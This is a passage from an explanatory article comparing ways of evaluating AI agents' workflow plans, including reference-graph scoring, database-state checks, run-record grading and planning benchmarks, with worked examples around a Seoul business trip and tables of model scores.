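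Existing benchmarks can't be used to measure how much each property matters, because the classes of task differ in several properties at once. In household tasks, the agent lacks some information, takes many turns and controls a simulated body, so any of these could cause a low score. A cleaner test would add the location of every object to the ALFWorld prompt and leave the rest of the task unchanged. Any improvement would then come from the added information alone.

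## How to tell whether a generated workflow is correct

Researchers judge a generated workflow either by comparing it with a reference workflow or by running it and inspecting the result. Comparison takes little effort, and it suits tasks that a benchmark cannot easily run, such as grilling chicken wings. But many tasks have more than one good workflow, so a correct one may not match the reference. Running a workflow avoids much of this problem but requires working tools, realistic data and a way to recognise success.

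### Comparing steps and arrows with a reference

Qiao and colleagues score answers on WorFBench with a program called WorfEval. It takes a model's numbered list of steps and the arrows between them, and gives one score for the order of the list and another for the graph.

1. The program matches the steps. A model may write "reserve a plane ticket" where the reference has "book flight", so the program measures how similar two steps are with a sentence encoder, as in the retrieval check. A similarity below 0.6 counts as zero. If several steps resemble the same reference step, the program chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
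2. It checks the order. For each valid order of the reference graph, it finds the longest series of matched steps that the model lists in that same order, ignoring any steps in between. The best result over all the valid orders is *l*.
3. It checks the arrows. It looks for the largest set of matched steps on which the two graphs agree about every pair, meaning that both have the same arrow or neither has one. This is the maximum common induced subgraph, and *k* is its number of steps.
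4. It turns *l* and *k* into F1 scores, which take account of both superfluous and missing steps.

```
order:  precision = l / steps in the answer    recall = l / steps in the reference
graph:  precision = k / steps in the answer    recall = k / steps in the reference
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose a model writes the Seoul trip as a single chain, A→B→C→D→E. That order is one of the six valid ones, so *l* is 5 and the order score is 1.0. The chain adds an arrow from B to C and omits the reference's arrow from B to E. Both differences involve B, so the graphs agree on the other four steps. Therefore *k* is 4, precision and recall are both 4/5, and the graph score is 0.8.

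The table gives this and other answers for the trip. The scores follow from the formulas, leaving out the START and END markers.

| Answer | Order | Graph | Does the trip work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same graph as the reference | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes, in 7 seconds |
| Chain A→B→C→D→E | 1.0 | 0.8 | Yes, in 12 seconds |
| Chain A→C→B→D→E | 1.0 | 0.6 | Yes, in 12 seconds |
| Reference without the arrow D→E | 1.0 | 0.8 | No, the message may lack the hotel |
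| A and B merged, encoder matches the merged step to B | 0.89 | 0.89 | Yes, if the executor can search and book |
| A and B merged, encoder matches the merged step to A | 0.89 | 0.67 | Yes, if the executor can search and book |

The chain A→B→C→D→E still gets the employee to Seoul, but it runs more slowly. Omitting the arrow from the hotel booking to the message carries the same penalty, although it can spoil the trip. With the durations used earlier, the message would go out when the flight booking finishes at 5 seconds, one second before the hotel confirms.

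The penalty for writing a chain also depends on which valid order the model chooses. All six valid orders take equally long when run one step at a time, but as chains, two score 0.8 and four score 0.6. The encoder also affects the score. The arrow from the merged step "find and book a flight" to the message agrees with the reference if the encoder matches that step to the booking, but counts as a mistake if it matches the step to the search.

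The graph score can be higher than the order score for a poor answer. If the reference is a→b→c and the answer is "c, a" with no arrows, the answer omits one step and lists the other two backwards. Its order score is 0.4, since only one of its two steps can be matched in the right order. But its graph score is 0.8, because neither graph has a direct arrow between a and c, so both steps count as matched.

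Two shortcuts make the scores a little less reliable. The first is using sentence similarity, which is only a rough guide to meaning, so "book the flight" and "cancel the flight" may well be similar enough to match. The second is that, to save time, the program checks at most 20 valid orders of each reference. Five unconnected steps can be ordered in 120 ways, so a correct list could lose points. About 4% of the test workflows have more than 20 valid orders.

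### What models scored in 2024

Qiao and colleagues gave each model two worked examples before the test tasks. The table shows average scores over the four classes of task, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the last column, the models received the correct steps and only had to draw the arrows between them.

| Model | Order | Graph | Graph with correct steps supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.32 | 52.47 | 74.63 |
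| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.70 | 52.53 | 75.72 |
| o1-preview | 66.70 | 51.63 | – |
| Qwen-2-72B | 67.24 | 50.46 | 69.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.60 | 49.59 | 67.98 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 60.39 | 43.69 | 62.00 |

These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 had existing solutions to work from when it drafted the reference workflows, but it had none in the test and scored low. Its scores tended to be lower for workflows with more steps and arrows.

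After training on WorFBench, the small model Qwen-2-7B scored 79.35 for order and 70.38 for graphs on tasks from the same datasets, far above GPT-4. But on the held-out database tasks, its graph score was 48.72, below GPT-4's 54.36. On the other held-out dataset, Seal-Tools, whose workflows average only two or three steps, it scored slightly higher than GPT-4, at 82.82 against 80.25.

One likely reason for the uneven gains is that the model learned the conventions of the references, such as how finely they divide a household task. A model that has never seen those conventions can lose points for a sensible plan. The scores therefore reflect both planning ability and familiarity with the conventions, so they are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for estimating how many of a model's plans would work.

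### Are models worse at graphs than at sequences?

Qiao and colleagues conclude from the two scores that models find graphs harder to plan than sequences. Their argument can be set out as follows:

- The order score measures how well a model plans a sequence, and the graph score measures how well it plans a graph.
- Every model scored lower on graphs than on order.
- A point on one scale represents as much ability as a point on the other.
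- Therefore, models are worse at planning graphs than at planning sequences.

The difference between the order score and the graph score ranged from 14 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 20 for GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The scores are not in dispute, but treating the two scales as equivalent is questionable because the graph score is usually stricter. Suppose the reference is a→b→c and a model makes one mistake, swapping the first two steps to give b→a→c. The order score is 0.67, since two of the three steps are still in the right order. The graph score is only 0.33, because no two steps are connected the same way in both graphs.

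A model could thus be equally good at both kinds of planning and still show a large gap between its scores. In the Seoul chain, for example, the list of steps can be perfect while the graph loses points for arrows that impose an unnecessary order.

The test with the correct steps supplied partly answers this objection. The models received the steps in a valid order, so they could not lose points for wording steps poorly or dividing the task incorrectly. GPT-4's score rose from 52.47 to 74.63, still about 25 points short of a perfect graph, so roughly half of its lost points came from the arrows alone. Those mistakes are real disagreements with the reference rather than a result of the strict scale.

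Even so, the test does not show that arrows are harder than steps. A natural baseline would join the supplied steps in a straight line, ignoring dependencies. It would score 100 whenever the reference is a chain and 80 on the Seoul trip with the steps in their usual order, so a model that scores 75 has not clearly done better.

Some of the disagreements are also harmless or debatable. One task was to analyse an access log, look up a library's internet policy and fetch figures for an advertising campaign. The three requests are independent, but o1-preview made the second and third wait for the first. Qiao and colleagues count this as an error in the graph, which scores 0.67 on WorfEval, although the plan would still deliver all three results. The references also contain unnecessary arrows, such as the one that delays preheating the grill in the chicken recipe, and a model that correctly leaves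 out such an arrow loses points.

The scores by task class fit this explanation. With the correct steps supplied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89.27 on problem-solving tasks but only 62.06 on everyday procedures from WikiHow. Cooks and gardeners can often do steps in several orders, so the WikiHow references are probably the easiest to dispute. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the models of 2024 often drew arrows that differed from the reference, even when they had the right steps.

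### Counting the edits

In OrchestrationBench, Ahn and colleagues use another comparison, graph edit distance, which is the smallest number of changes, such as adding or deleting an arrow, that turns the model's graph into the reference. They divide this distance by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1, so a workflow that matches the reference scores 1.

If a model planning the Seoul trip makes the hotel booking wait for the flight, correcting the graph takes one edit, to delete the extra arrow. It also takes one edit to add the missing arrow if the model lets the itinerary go out before the hotel is booked. Like WorfEval, edit distance counts differences without distinguishing those that would spoil the trip from those that wouldn't.

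The score also covers the specialist model chosen for each step and the step's status, such as pending or completed. A wrong specialist has a weight of 0.8 and a wrong status has a weight of 0.2. Ahn and colleagues chose these weights by intuition. They also left out tasks with ambiguous or multiple solutions to make comparison with a single reference fairer.

Each model ran all 317 English planning cases three times. The overall score counts an unusable output as zero, while the structure and component scores cover only usable outputs.

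| Model | Overall | Structure | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.850 | 0.814 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.792 | 0.793 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.675 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| GPT-5 | 0.583 | 0.684 | 0.754 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 0.057 | 0.678 | 0.726 |

GPT-5 scored lower than Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model by most measures. It also scored lower on the Korean data, 0.524 to 0.682, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

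Unusable outputs explain part of the gap. If structure and components count equally in the overall score, GPT-5 failed to produce a usable workflow in about a fifth of cases and Qwen3-8B in about an eighth. EXAONE's usable workflows were about as good as GPT-5's, but by the same estimate more than nine in ten of its outputs were unusable, so its overall score measures its ability to follow the format far more than its ability to plan. For GPT-5, excluding unusable outputs closes only about half of the gap.

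Low reasoning effort may explain some of the rest. Ahn and colleagues set all reasoning models to low effort, and GPT-5 depended heavily on reasoning in FuncBenchGen, the test with hidden graphs of functions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro came first at the same setting, so this explanation works only if low effort hurt GPT-5 much more than Gemini.

GPT-5 may also have divided the tasks differently. The prompt contains many rules about when to start a new workflow, when to add a step to an old one and which earlier workflows to copy into the answer. A model that breaks one of these rules loses points even if its specialists would have completed the task. Ahn and colleagues scored the workflows without running them, so we can't tell from their results whether a low-scoring plan would have failed or was only unconventional.

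GPT-5 came first in FuncBenchGen, so a general weakness with dependencies is the least likely explanation for its low score here. The score probably reflects how GPT-5 at low effort handled this format and its rules more than its ability to plan a trip.

### Running the workflow on a platform

Chat2Workflow, the 2026 benchmark for visual platforms, runs the workflows that models write. Zhong and colleagues wrote 27 tasks, each a conversation of two to four rounds in which the user changes the requirements. The tasks contain 79 requests in total, each with three test cases.

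In one task, the user first asks for a workflow that turns a description of someone's learning goals into a study plan. In the next round, the workflow has to produce a whole tutorial, with a syllabus and a section for each chapter, so the model has to add an Iteration node for the chapters and connect its output to the final text.

Every answer goes through two stages. The structural check produces a pass rate, and an answer has to meet all of these conditions:

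- The answer has the required parts, and a program can read it.
- It converts into a file that the platform can import.
- It has the inputs and outputs that the user asked for.
- A judge model, GPT-5.1, finds no contradiction between the model's explanation and its workflow, and finds all the nodes that the task needs.

The program then runs the workflow on the test cases. A case counts as solved if the run finishes, any files have the right type, and the judge model decides that any text meets all the requirements. The table gives averages over three attempts.

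| Model | Passed the structural check | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.17% | 60.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.31% | 47.96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.51% | 47.40% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.20% | 46.55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.26% | 34.46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.92% | 6.61% |

Even for the best of the 15 models, about a quarter of the cases that passed the structural check did not produce the right result. The gap was widest for GLM-4.6 on education tasks, where it passed 72.73% of cases and solved 25.25%. Ranking models by the structural check can also give the wrong order. On software-development tasks, GLM-4.6 passed 45.83% of cases and solved 5.55%, while its successor, GLM-4.7, passed only 41.67% but solved 19.45%.

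A workflow can also fail the structural check and still work. In the tutorial task, GLM-4.6 used two node types that it had not declared in its preliminary list. Zhong and colleagues count this contradiction as a failure, although a platform needs only the workflow, not the list.

Changing requirements made the tasks harder, and both rates fell over successive rounds for most models. Some failures were easy to repair. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 detailed guidelines, up to five attempts and automatic fixes for common errors, the share of tasks it solved rose by 6.05 percentage points. GPT-5.1's share rose by 4.78 points.

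A run can count as a success here even if its content is wrong. If the user asks for a spreadsheet, the program checks the file's type but not its numbers. If the workflow returns only files, no judge looks at the result. A run can also fail for reasons unrelated to the graph. Many nodes call a language model, which Zhong and colleagues held constant, so a good workflow may fail because that model writes a poor chapter.

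The judge model, GPT-5.1, makes mistakes too. Three volunteers reviewed its reasoning and verdicts, and a verdict counted as sound only if all three agreed that the judge had followed its instructions. They approved 97.18% of 355 verdicts on structure and 93.09% of 463 verdicts on results. Roughly 7% of the verdicts on results were questionable, which is much larger than the half-point gap between the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 was also one of the models tested, but its modest score doesn't suggest that it favoured itself.

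### Checking what changed in the database

When an agent books a hotel, the most direct evidence of success is a correct booking in the hotel's records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a sandbox called ThinkingBox, with 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. The agent chooses its tool calls during the run and need not write a plan first, so the test measures the effects of the run rather than the quality of a written workflow.

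Each task starts with a fresh copy of a small database, a set of tools and a policy that can exceed 3,000 words. GPT-5.4-mini plays the user, opening with a fixed request and revealing further facts only when the agent asks. In one retail task, a customer wants to upgrade their membership to get free shipping and will give a name and email address on request. The agent has to find the account, check the rules and make the change.

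When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with its expected state. Each check returns 1 or 0, and the program multiplies the results, so one wrong, missing or extra record fails the whole attempt. In 30 tasks, a judge model also checks the final message, for example to make sure the agent has not revealed confidential information about a hotel.

This method works better on the Seoul examples than comparing graphs does. All six orders of the trip result in the same bookings, so all six would pass, whether the agent treats searching and booking as one step or two. An agent that buys a second ticket after a lost confirmation would fail, even though its original plan was correct.

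Li, Ko and colleagues ran every task 20 times on each of 18 models, or 10,140 attempts per model. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
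| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

The last column uses the plain counts. Li, Ko and colleagues also report an estimate called pass^20, which raises each task's success rate to the twentieth power and averages the results. This estimate is higher than the plain count for most models, because a task solved 19 times out of 20 counts as 0.36 instead of 0. GPT-5.4 scores 30.6% on pass^20 and Kimi-K3 scores 17.6%.

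Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, with overlapping confidence intervals, but Opus 5 was much more consistent. Of the 507 tasks, it solved 241 every time and 106 never, which leaves 160 with mixed results, compared with 334 for GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra was the most predictable of the six models. It either always or never solved 378 tasks, so a company could find out in advance which jobs to give it. Kimi-K3's results varied between attempts on four out of five tasks.

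Retrying helps an erratic model only if there is a way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Retrying also helps less in real work than in the sandbox, where every attempt starts with a clean database. In an analysis of nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, 43% left behind something that should not have been there. A second attempt at the Seoul trip might start with an unwanted hotel booking already in place.

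Repeated runs can also expose faults in a fixed workflow. If the Seoul graph lacks the arrow from the hotel booking to the message, a flight booking that takes 3 seconds triggers the message before the hotel has confirmed. When the airline's system is slow and the booking takes 5 seconds, the hotel confirms first and the message is complete. A single run could therefore miss the fault, but 20 runs with varying delays would probably reveal it.

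The same analysis shows that a weaker check, one that looked only for outward signs of success, would have accepted two-thirds of the failures. Of the failed attempts, 85% ended with an apparently normal closing message. In 81%, the agent had also made at least one call that changes the database. In 67%, the last tool result contained no explicit error either.

### What the database check leaves out

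In 477 of the 507 tasks, nothing checks what the agent tells the user. An agent could book the right hotel, give the user the wrong address and still pass. Li, Ko and colleagues accepted this gap so that verdicts wouldn't vary between judge models.

Each task also has only one correct final database state, so tasks with several defensible outcomes were excluded. The simulated user always cooperates and never changes their mind, whereas real customers do both less and more than the script specifies.

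The simulated user also sometimes invented facts. Two judge models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, examined 19,390 of its replies, debated the cases on which they disagreed, and labelled 6.3% as unsupported. Two people checked a sample of 60 replies labelled unsupported and confirmed only about half. They also checked 60 replies that the judges had accepted, and agreed with the judges on all of them. The true rate may therefore be nearer 3%, although the judges could have missed a few inventions that did not appear in the sample of 60 accepted replies.

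The judges flagged 23.9% of the user's replies in conversations with GPT-5.2, but only 0.4% in those with Qwen3.6-27B. The judges' errors may explain some of that difference, but it suggests that the user was less reliable with some agents than with others.

Familiarity with the environment matters here, as it did in WorFBench. Li, Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 separate tasks in the sandbox, using the verdict as the reward. Its average success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, higher than that of GPT-6 Astra, which had not been trained in the sandbox. The verdicts are therefore consistent enough to learn from, and a general-purpose model's score may understate what it could do after some practice with the same tools.

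### Looking at how the agent got there

A correct final state does not show whether the agent followed a sound procedure. Suppose company policy limits hotels to $300 a night. An agent that never checks the limit but happens to choose a $250 room makes the same booking as an agent that does check. *Claw-Eval-Live* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades the record of the run as well as its result.

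The benchmark has 105 tasks, of which 87 use simulated business services and 18 involve repairing files or software on a computer. Its designers based the mix of tasks on the 500 most popular items in ClawHub, a public collection of add-on skills, to keep it close to what people want from agents. They plan to rebuild the benchmark as demand changes.

The grader usually gives 15–20% of the marks for consulting the right sources, 40–60% for correct facts and figures, and 10–20% for making the required changes. GPT-5.4 scores qualities that fixed rules cannot assess, such as a report's organisation. An agent passes a task if it scores at least 0.80.

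Claude Opus 4.6 passed 66.7% of the tasks, the most of 13 models, followed by GPT-5.4 with 63.8%. Every model passed at least 72% of the repair tasks, which programs grade without a judge model, but none passed more than 60% of the tasks involving business services. Some answers looked good but lacked evidence of the work. For example, when asked to prepare for a new employee's arrival, agents often wrote polished but generic documents without that employee's details.

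With partial marks, an agent can score 0.80 or more without making the required change, if that change is worth 10–20% and the agent does everything else perfectly. Unless the grader for that task has a stricter rule, the agent could pass after giving an employee an excellent travel briefing but not booking the hotel. ThinkingBox's all-or-nothing verdict prevents this, but gives no credit for an attempt that is nearly right.

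The judge, GPT-5.4, may also be biased, because it came second in a ranking based partly on its own judgments. Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and limit it by giving the judge the record of the run and a written marking scheme, and by using it only where fixed rules are insufficient.

The two benchmarks give very different results for Claude Opus 4.6. It came first in Claw-Eval-Live but averaged only 32.1% in ThinkingBox, where the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 59.2%. Opus 4.6 did reasonably well on ThinkingBox's retail tasks, at 68.6%, but succeeded in only 8.3% of its attempts at car insurance tasks. The benchmarks' tasks, harnesses and grading rules all differ, so the cause is unclear. A single benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better than another at workflows in general.

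### Which faults each method would catch

The table applies three of these methods to possible faults in the Seoul trip.

| Fault | Comparison with a reference graph | Check of the final database | Check of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel search waits for the flight booking unnecessarily | Lowers the score | Ignores it | Usually ignores it |
| The agent books the hotel for the wrong night | Misses it if the step only reads "book hotel" | Catches it | Catches it |
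| The agent buys a second ticket after a timeout | Misses it, since it happens during the run | Catches it | Catches it if the grader looks for duplicates |
| The agent never checks the price limit, but the room is cheap enough | Catches it if the reference includes the check | Misses it | Catches it if the grader looks for the check |
| The bookings are right, but the agent tells the employee the wrong address | Misses it | Misses it unless a rule covers the message | Catches it if the marking scheme covers the message |

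None of these methods handles choices that depend on judgment well. Two hotels near COEX may suit the employee equally well, but a database check that accepts only one final state would reject one of them. Ahn and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out tasks with several good solutions, as do Li, Ko and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues keep some open-ended tasks, so they have to rely on a judge model to decide whether an answer is good enough.

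## Planning everything first or deciding step by step

An agent can write the whole workflow before it runs anything, or it can choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. For the Seoul trip, an agent that plans everything first would write all five steps and their arrows before the first search. A step-by-step agent would start with a flight search and decide what to do next once it has the list of flights.

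The main advantage of a complete plan is that people and programs can examine it before it runs. A program can check that the arrows form no cycle, that every tool exists and that each input has a source. The harness can also find steps to run at the same time.

A complete plan also saves model responses. In the earlier timing example, making all the available calls together cut the time for the trip task from 30 seconds to 19. If the model writes all five calls in one response, using labels for results that don't exist yet, and adds a closing message at the end, the task takes 13 seconds. The model never looks at the search results, though, so the plan needs a fixed rule for choosing the flight and hotel, such as "take the cheapest".

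Planning ahead can also prevent an early step from spoiling a later one. In the earlier budget example, the flight and the hotel together cost more than the employee has. An agent that buys the flight before looking at hotels discovers this too late. It can avoid the problem by planning to search for both and compare total costs before buying either. A step-by-step agent could do the same, but only if it thinks of the hotel while choosing the flight.

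Deciding step by step helps when an agent doesn't have all the information it needs at the start. An agent booking travel doesn't know which flights have seats until it searches, and a robot may not know where a potato is until it looks. An agent that plans everything first has to guess, include a branch for each possibility, or cover the uncertain part with one coarse step, while an agent that decides step by step can respond to what it finds.

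### Planning, acting and revising

Many systems combine the two approaches. The agent writes a plan, carries out part of it, and rewrites the rest when something unexpected happens:

```
write a plan for the whole goal
repeat until the goal is reached:
    run the steps whose inputs are ready
    compare the results with what the plan assumed
    if they differ: rewrite the steps that have not run yet
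```

Suppose the plan has the employee landing on Monday, but the only flight with available seats lands on Tuesday morning. The agent keeps the flight search results, changes the check-in date and searches for hotels again. This works because it has not bought anything yet. If it had already paid for a hotel room for Monday night, rewriting the plan would not get the money back. So it makes sense to put searches and other harmless steps early, and purchases as late as possible.

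The method depends on noticing when the plan needs revision. An error message makes this easy, but a search that finds a flight landing on Tuesday returns no error. The agent can notice the conflict only if the plan records its assumptions, for example by labelling the hotel search "for arrival on Monday". ADaPT has the same weakness when its executor wrongly reports success.

Agents that plan first also differ in how often they revise the plan. An agent that rewrites its plan after every result is close to a step-by-step agent, except that it always has a current plan for the user to read. Frequent revision requires more model responses and gives the agent more chances to replace a good plan with a worse one.

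### What the Agent Planning Benchmark measures

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested both kinds of planning on 12 models that accept images as well as text. The benchmark has 4,209 cases from 22 domains, in five settings:

| Setting | Cases | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete planning | 1,109 | Write a whole plan and a list of tool calls with arguments |
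| Step-by-step planning | 900 | Continue a partly finished run by one, two or three actions |
| Irrelevant tools | 1,500 | Do either of the above with extra tools on the list |
| Broken tools | 300 | Choose the next action after a tool has failed |
| Unsolvable tasks | 400 | Recognise that the task can't be done and refuse |

The cases come from existing benchmarks and the traffic of a public agent platform, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped make them longer and harder. A judge model checks whether each plan is sound, executable and sufficient for the task, and sorts mistakes into six categories. The tool calls form a single list, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find steps to run in parallel.

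GPT-5 got 74.5% of the complete plans right and 77.4% of the step-by-step cases, while GPT-4o got 19.5% and 57.6%. These averages come from different sets of cases, and the step-by-step score mixes predictions of one, two and three actions. For a fairer comparison, Sun and colleagues also tested the models on the same 300 tasks in both settings, asking for only one action in the step-by-step version.

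| Model | Correct complete plans | Correct next actions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 86.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 87.3% | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.3% | 87.0% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.3% | 77.7% | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 15.7% | 68.7% | 53.0 |
| Average of all 12 models | 42.3% | 76.1% | 33.9 |

All 12 models did better at choosing the next action than at writing a complete plan. The difference was much smaller for the stronger models, mainly because they wrote better plans. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the share of correct plans rose by 52 percentage points and the share of correct next actions by 14.

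The next-action scores don't show that a step-by-step agent would complete more of these tasks. For each score, the model receives a record of earlier actions and adds one more, so its own early mistakes can't affect the result. Most complete plans have 6 to 15 steps. If GPT-5 had an independent 87.3% chance of getting each of ten actions right, it would get all ten right only 26% of the time, yet it wrote a correct complete plan for 80% of the tasks. The 26% is not a forecast, since an agent in a real run can often recover from a bad action, but it shows that the two columns measure very different amounts of work.

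The results for longer predictions support this reading. GPT-5 was right 87.3% of the time when it predicted one action, 77.7% for two and 67.3% for three. Predicting three actions in the middle of a run was apparently harder than writing the entire plan. This is probably because the model has to continue a run that someone else started, instead of choosing any sound route to the goal as it can in a complete plan, and has to predict actions whose inputs depend on results it hasn't seen.

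Length also affected the models differently. GPT-4o wrote correct plans for 36% of the tasks with at most five steps and 4% of those with more than 20. GPT-5 scored 78% and 75% for the same two groups. Its results fell much more with length in FuncBenchGen, where the functions had meaningless names and the model had to calculate the right final value. Here it only had to write a convincing plan with familiar tools. Good results on long plans may therefore depend on the tools having informative names.

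### Irrelevant tools

Sun and colleagues tested how well models ignore distractions by adding between two and ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones. GPT-5's share of correct complete plans fell by about 22 points, from 77.3% to 55.4%, but it lost only 6.7 points in step-by-step planning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12.3 points in complete planning and 0.9 points in step-by-step planning. Gemini 3 Pro lost 7.3 points in complete planning and improved slightly in step-by-step planning.

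Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of choices. A complete plan contains many calls, and a single wrong tool can ruin it. Their counts fit this explanation: GPT-5 used an irrelevant tool 115 times in about 750 complete plans and 23 times in about 750 step-by-step cases. If a complete plan has around ten calls and a step-by-step case has one, the error rate was about 1.5% per call in complete plans and 3% in step-by-step planning, so GPT-5 was no more likely to choose an irrelevant tool on any given call when it planned the whole task.

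A step-by-step agent also makes many calls, so it would encounter the same distractions repeatedly. Its advantage is that it sees what a wrong tool returns and can try another. In either case, removing irrelevant tools before the model starts planning should help. GPT-5 got 61.7% of complete plans right with two extra tools and 49.7% with ten.

### The argument for outside verifiers

Planning every step in advance is easiest to study when the model has all the information from the start. In Blocksworld, a standard example, a robot arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks, one block at a time. The task description gives every block, every possible action and the goal. Since nothing unexpected can happen, the model gains nothing by waiting to see the result of each action, and a program can check whether a plan works.

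Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) used such problems in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* to argue that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. Part of their evidence came from PlanBench, a benchmark that includes 600 Blocksworld tasks. Without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of them and GPT-4o solved 35.5%. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, neither model solved any of the tasks. Renaming leaves the structure of the problem unchanged, so it would make no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for a plan using the formal rules. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly retrieving plans that resembled the task rather than working them out.

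They also had a theoretical reason for doubt. A language model takes a constant amount of time to produce each token, however hard the problem is, and they thought such a system could not be reasoning in a principled way.

Asking the model to check its own work did not solve the problem. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at finding them. When it criticised its own answers, it did worse than when it answered only once, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

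Kambhampati and colleagues offered two explanations for the apparent success of agents on other tasks. The first was that some researchers had confused general knowledge about plans with executable plans. A model can easily write a sensible outline for a wedding, for example, but nobody checks whether the caterer and the band need the same entrance at the same time. The second was that other tasks took place in forgiving environments, where an agent could make a mistake and still reach the goal. This applies to many step-by-step agents. An ALFWorld agent that opens the wrong cabinet can close it and try the next one.

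Their solution was to combine the model with outside critics in a loop:

1. The model proposes a plan.
2. The critics check it. One might check the order of the actions, another the cost or the user's preferences.
3. If a critic finds a fault, the system sends the criticism back to the model, which proposes another plan.
4. The loop ends when every critic accepts the plan.

If the critics are sound, meaning they never accept a faulty plan, the final plan is correct. The system may still miss a valid plan, because the model has to propose it first. The guarantee covers only what the critics check. For the Seoul trip, a program can compare the check-in date with the landing date only if someone has thought of that rule. PowerDAG's library of prerequisites applies a similar idea to step-by-step planning.

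### Frontier models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models and much harder problems. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, so that the models could not have seen them in training. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps.

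The models received the problem in PDDL, the formal planning language, with two examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. They could not use tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The program VAL checked every plan. Corrêa and colleagues also made a version of each task in which they replaced all the names with random strings.

| System | Tasks solved out of 360 | With random names |
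|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar, a classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, a classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks overall than Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition, though not in every domain. In Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, it solved 44 of 45 tasks, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu. In Rovers, which involves coordinating vehicles that collect data, it solved 16, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu. The language models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats many times.

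The results with random names are the most direct evidence against the retrieval argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were random. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, for example by identifying a puzzle about pushing objects on a grid as Sokoban. It might then have recalled a known strategy. But it never recognised the other four domains. Its score fell by only seven tasks in each group, so memory of familiar puzzles cannot explain most of its success.

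The argument about constant time per token doesn't fit these models well either, because a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers and so spend longer on a harder problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more on the tasks with random names and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues had anticipated this reply and treated written reasoning as a change to the prompt or the training. That description may be fair, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the resulting system can plan.

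The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date, but the argument for checking their plans with an outside verifier is stronger. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues used a verifier to check which plans worked. A language model may return a long, plausible plan with an impossible move in the middle, whereas a classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan, so the user knows it has failed.

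Classical planners often solve a task within seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. Classical planners also remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan, which the comparison did not test because it accepted any valid plan. However, someone has to describe the problem formally before a classical planner can start. For a request such as "fly out on Monday evening and stay two nights", writing that description may be most of the work.

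Newer evidence suggests that models can improve their own plans when given a list of typical errors to look for. Sun and colleagues had six open models revise their answers. With the list, the models' share of correct complete plans rose by 13 to 29 percentage points. Without it, the change ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. Criticism from a critic model with the same list added 25 to 38 points. Neither method gives the guarantee that a sound verifier would.

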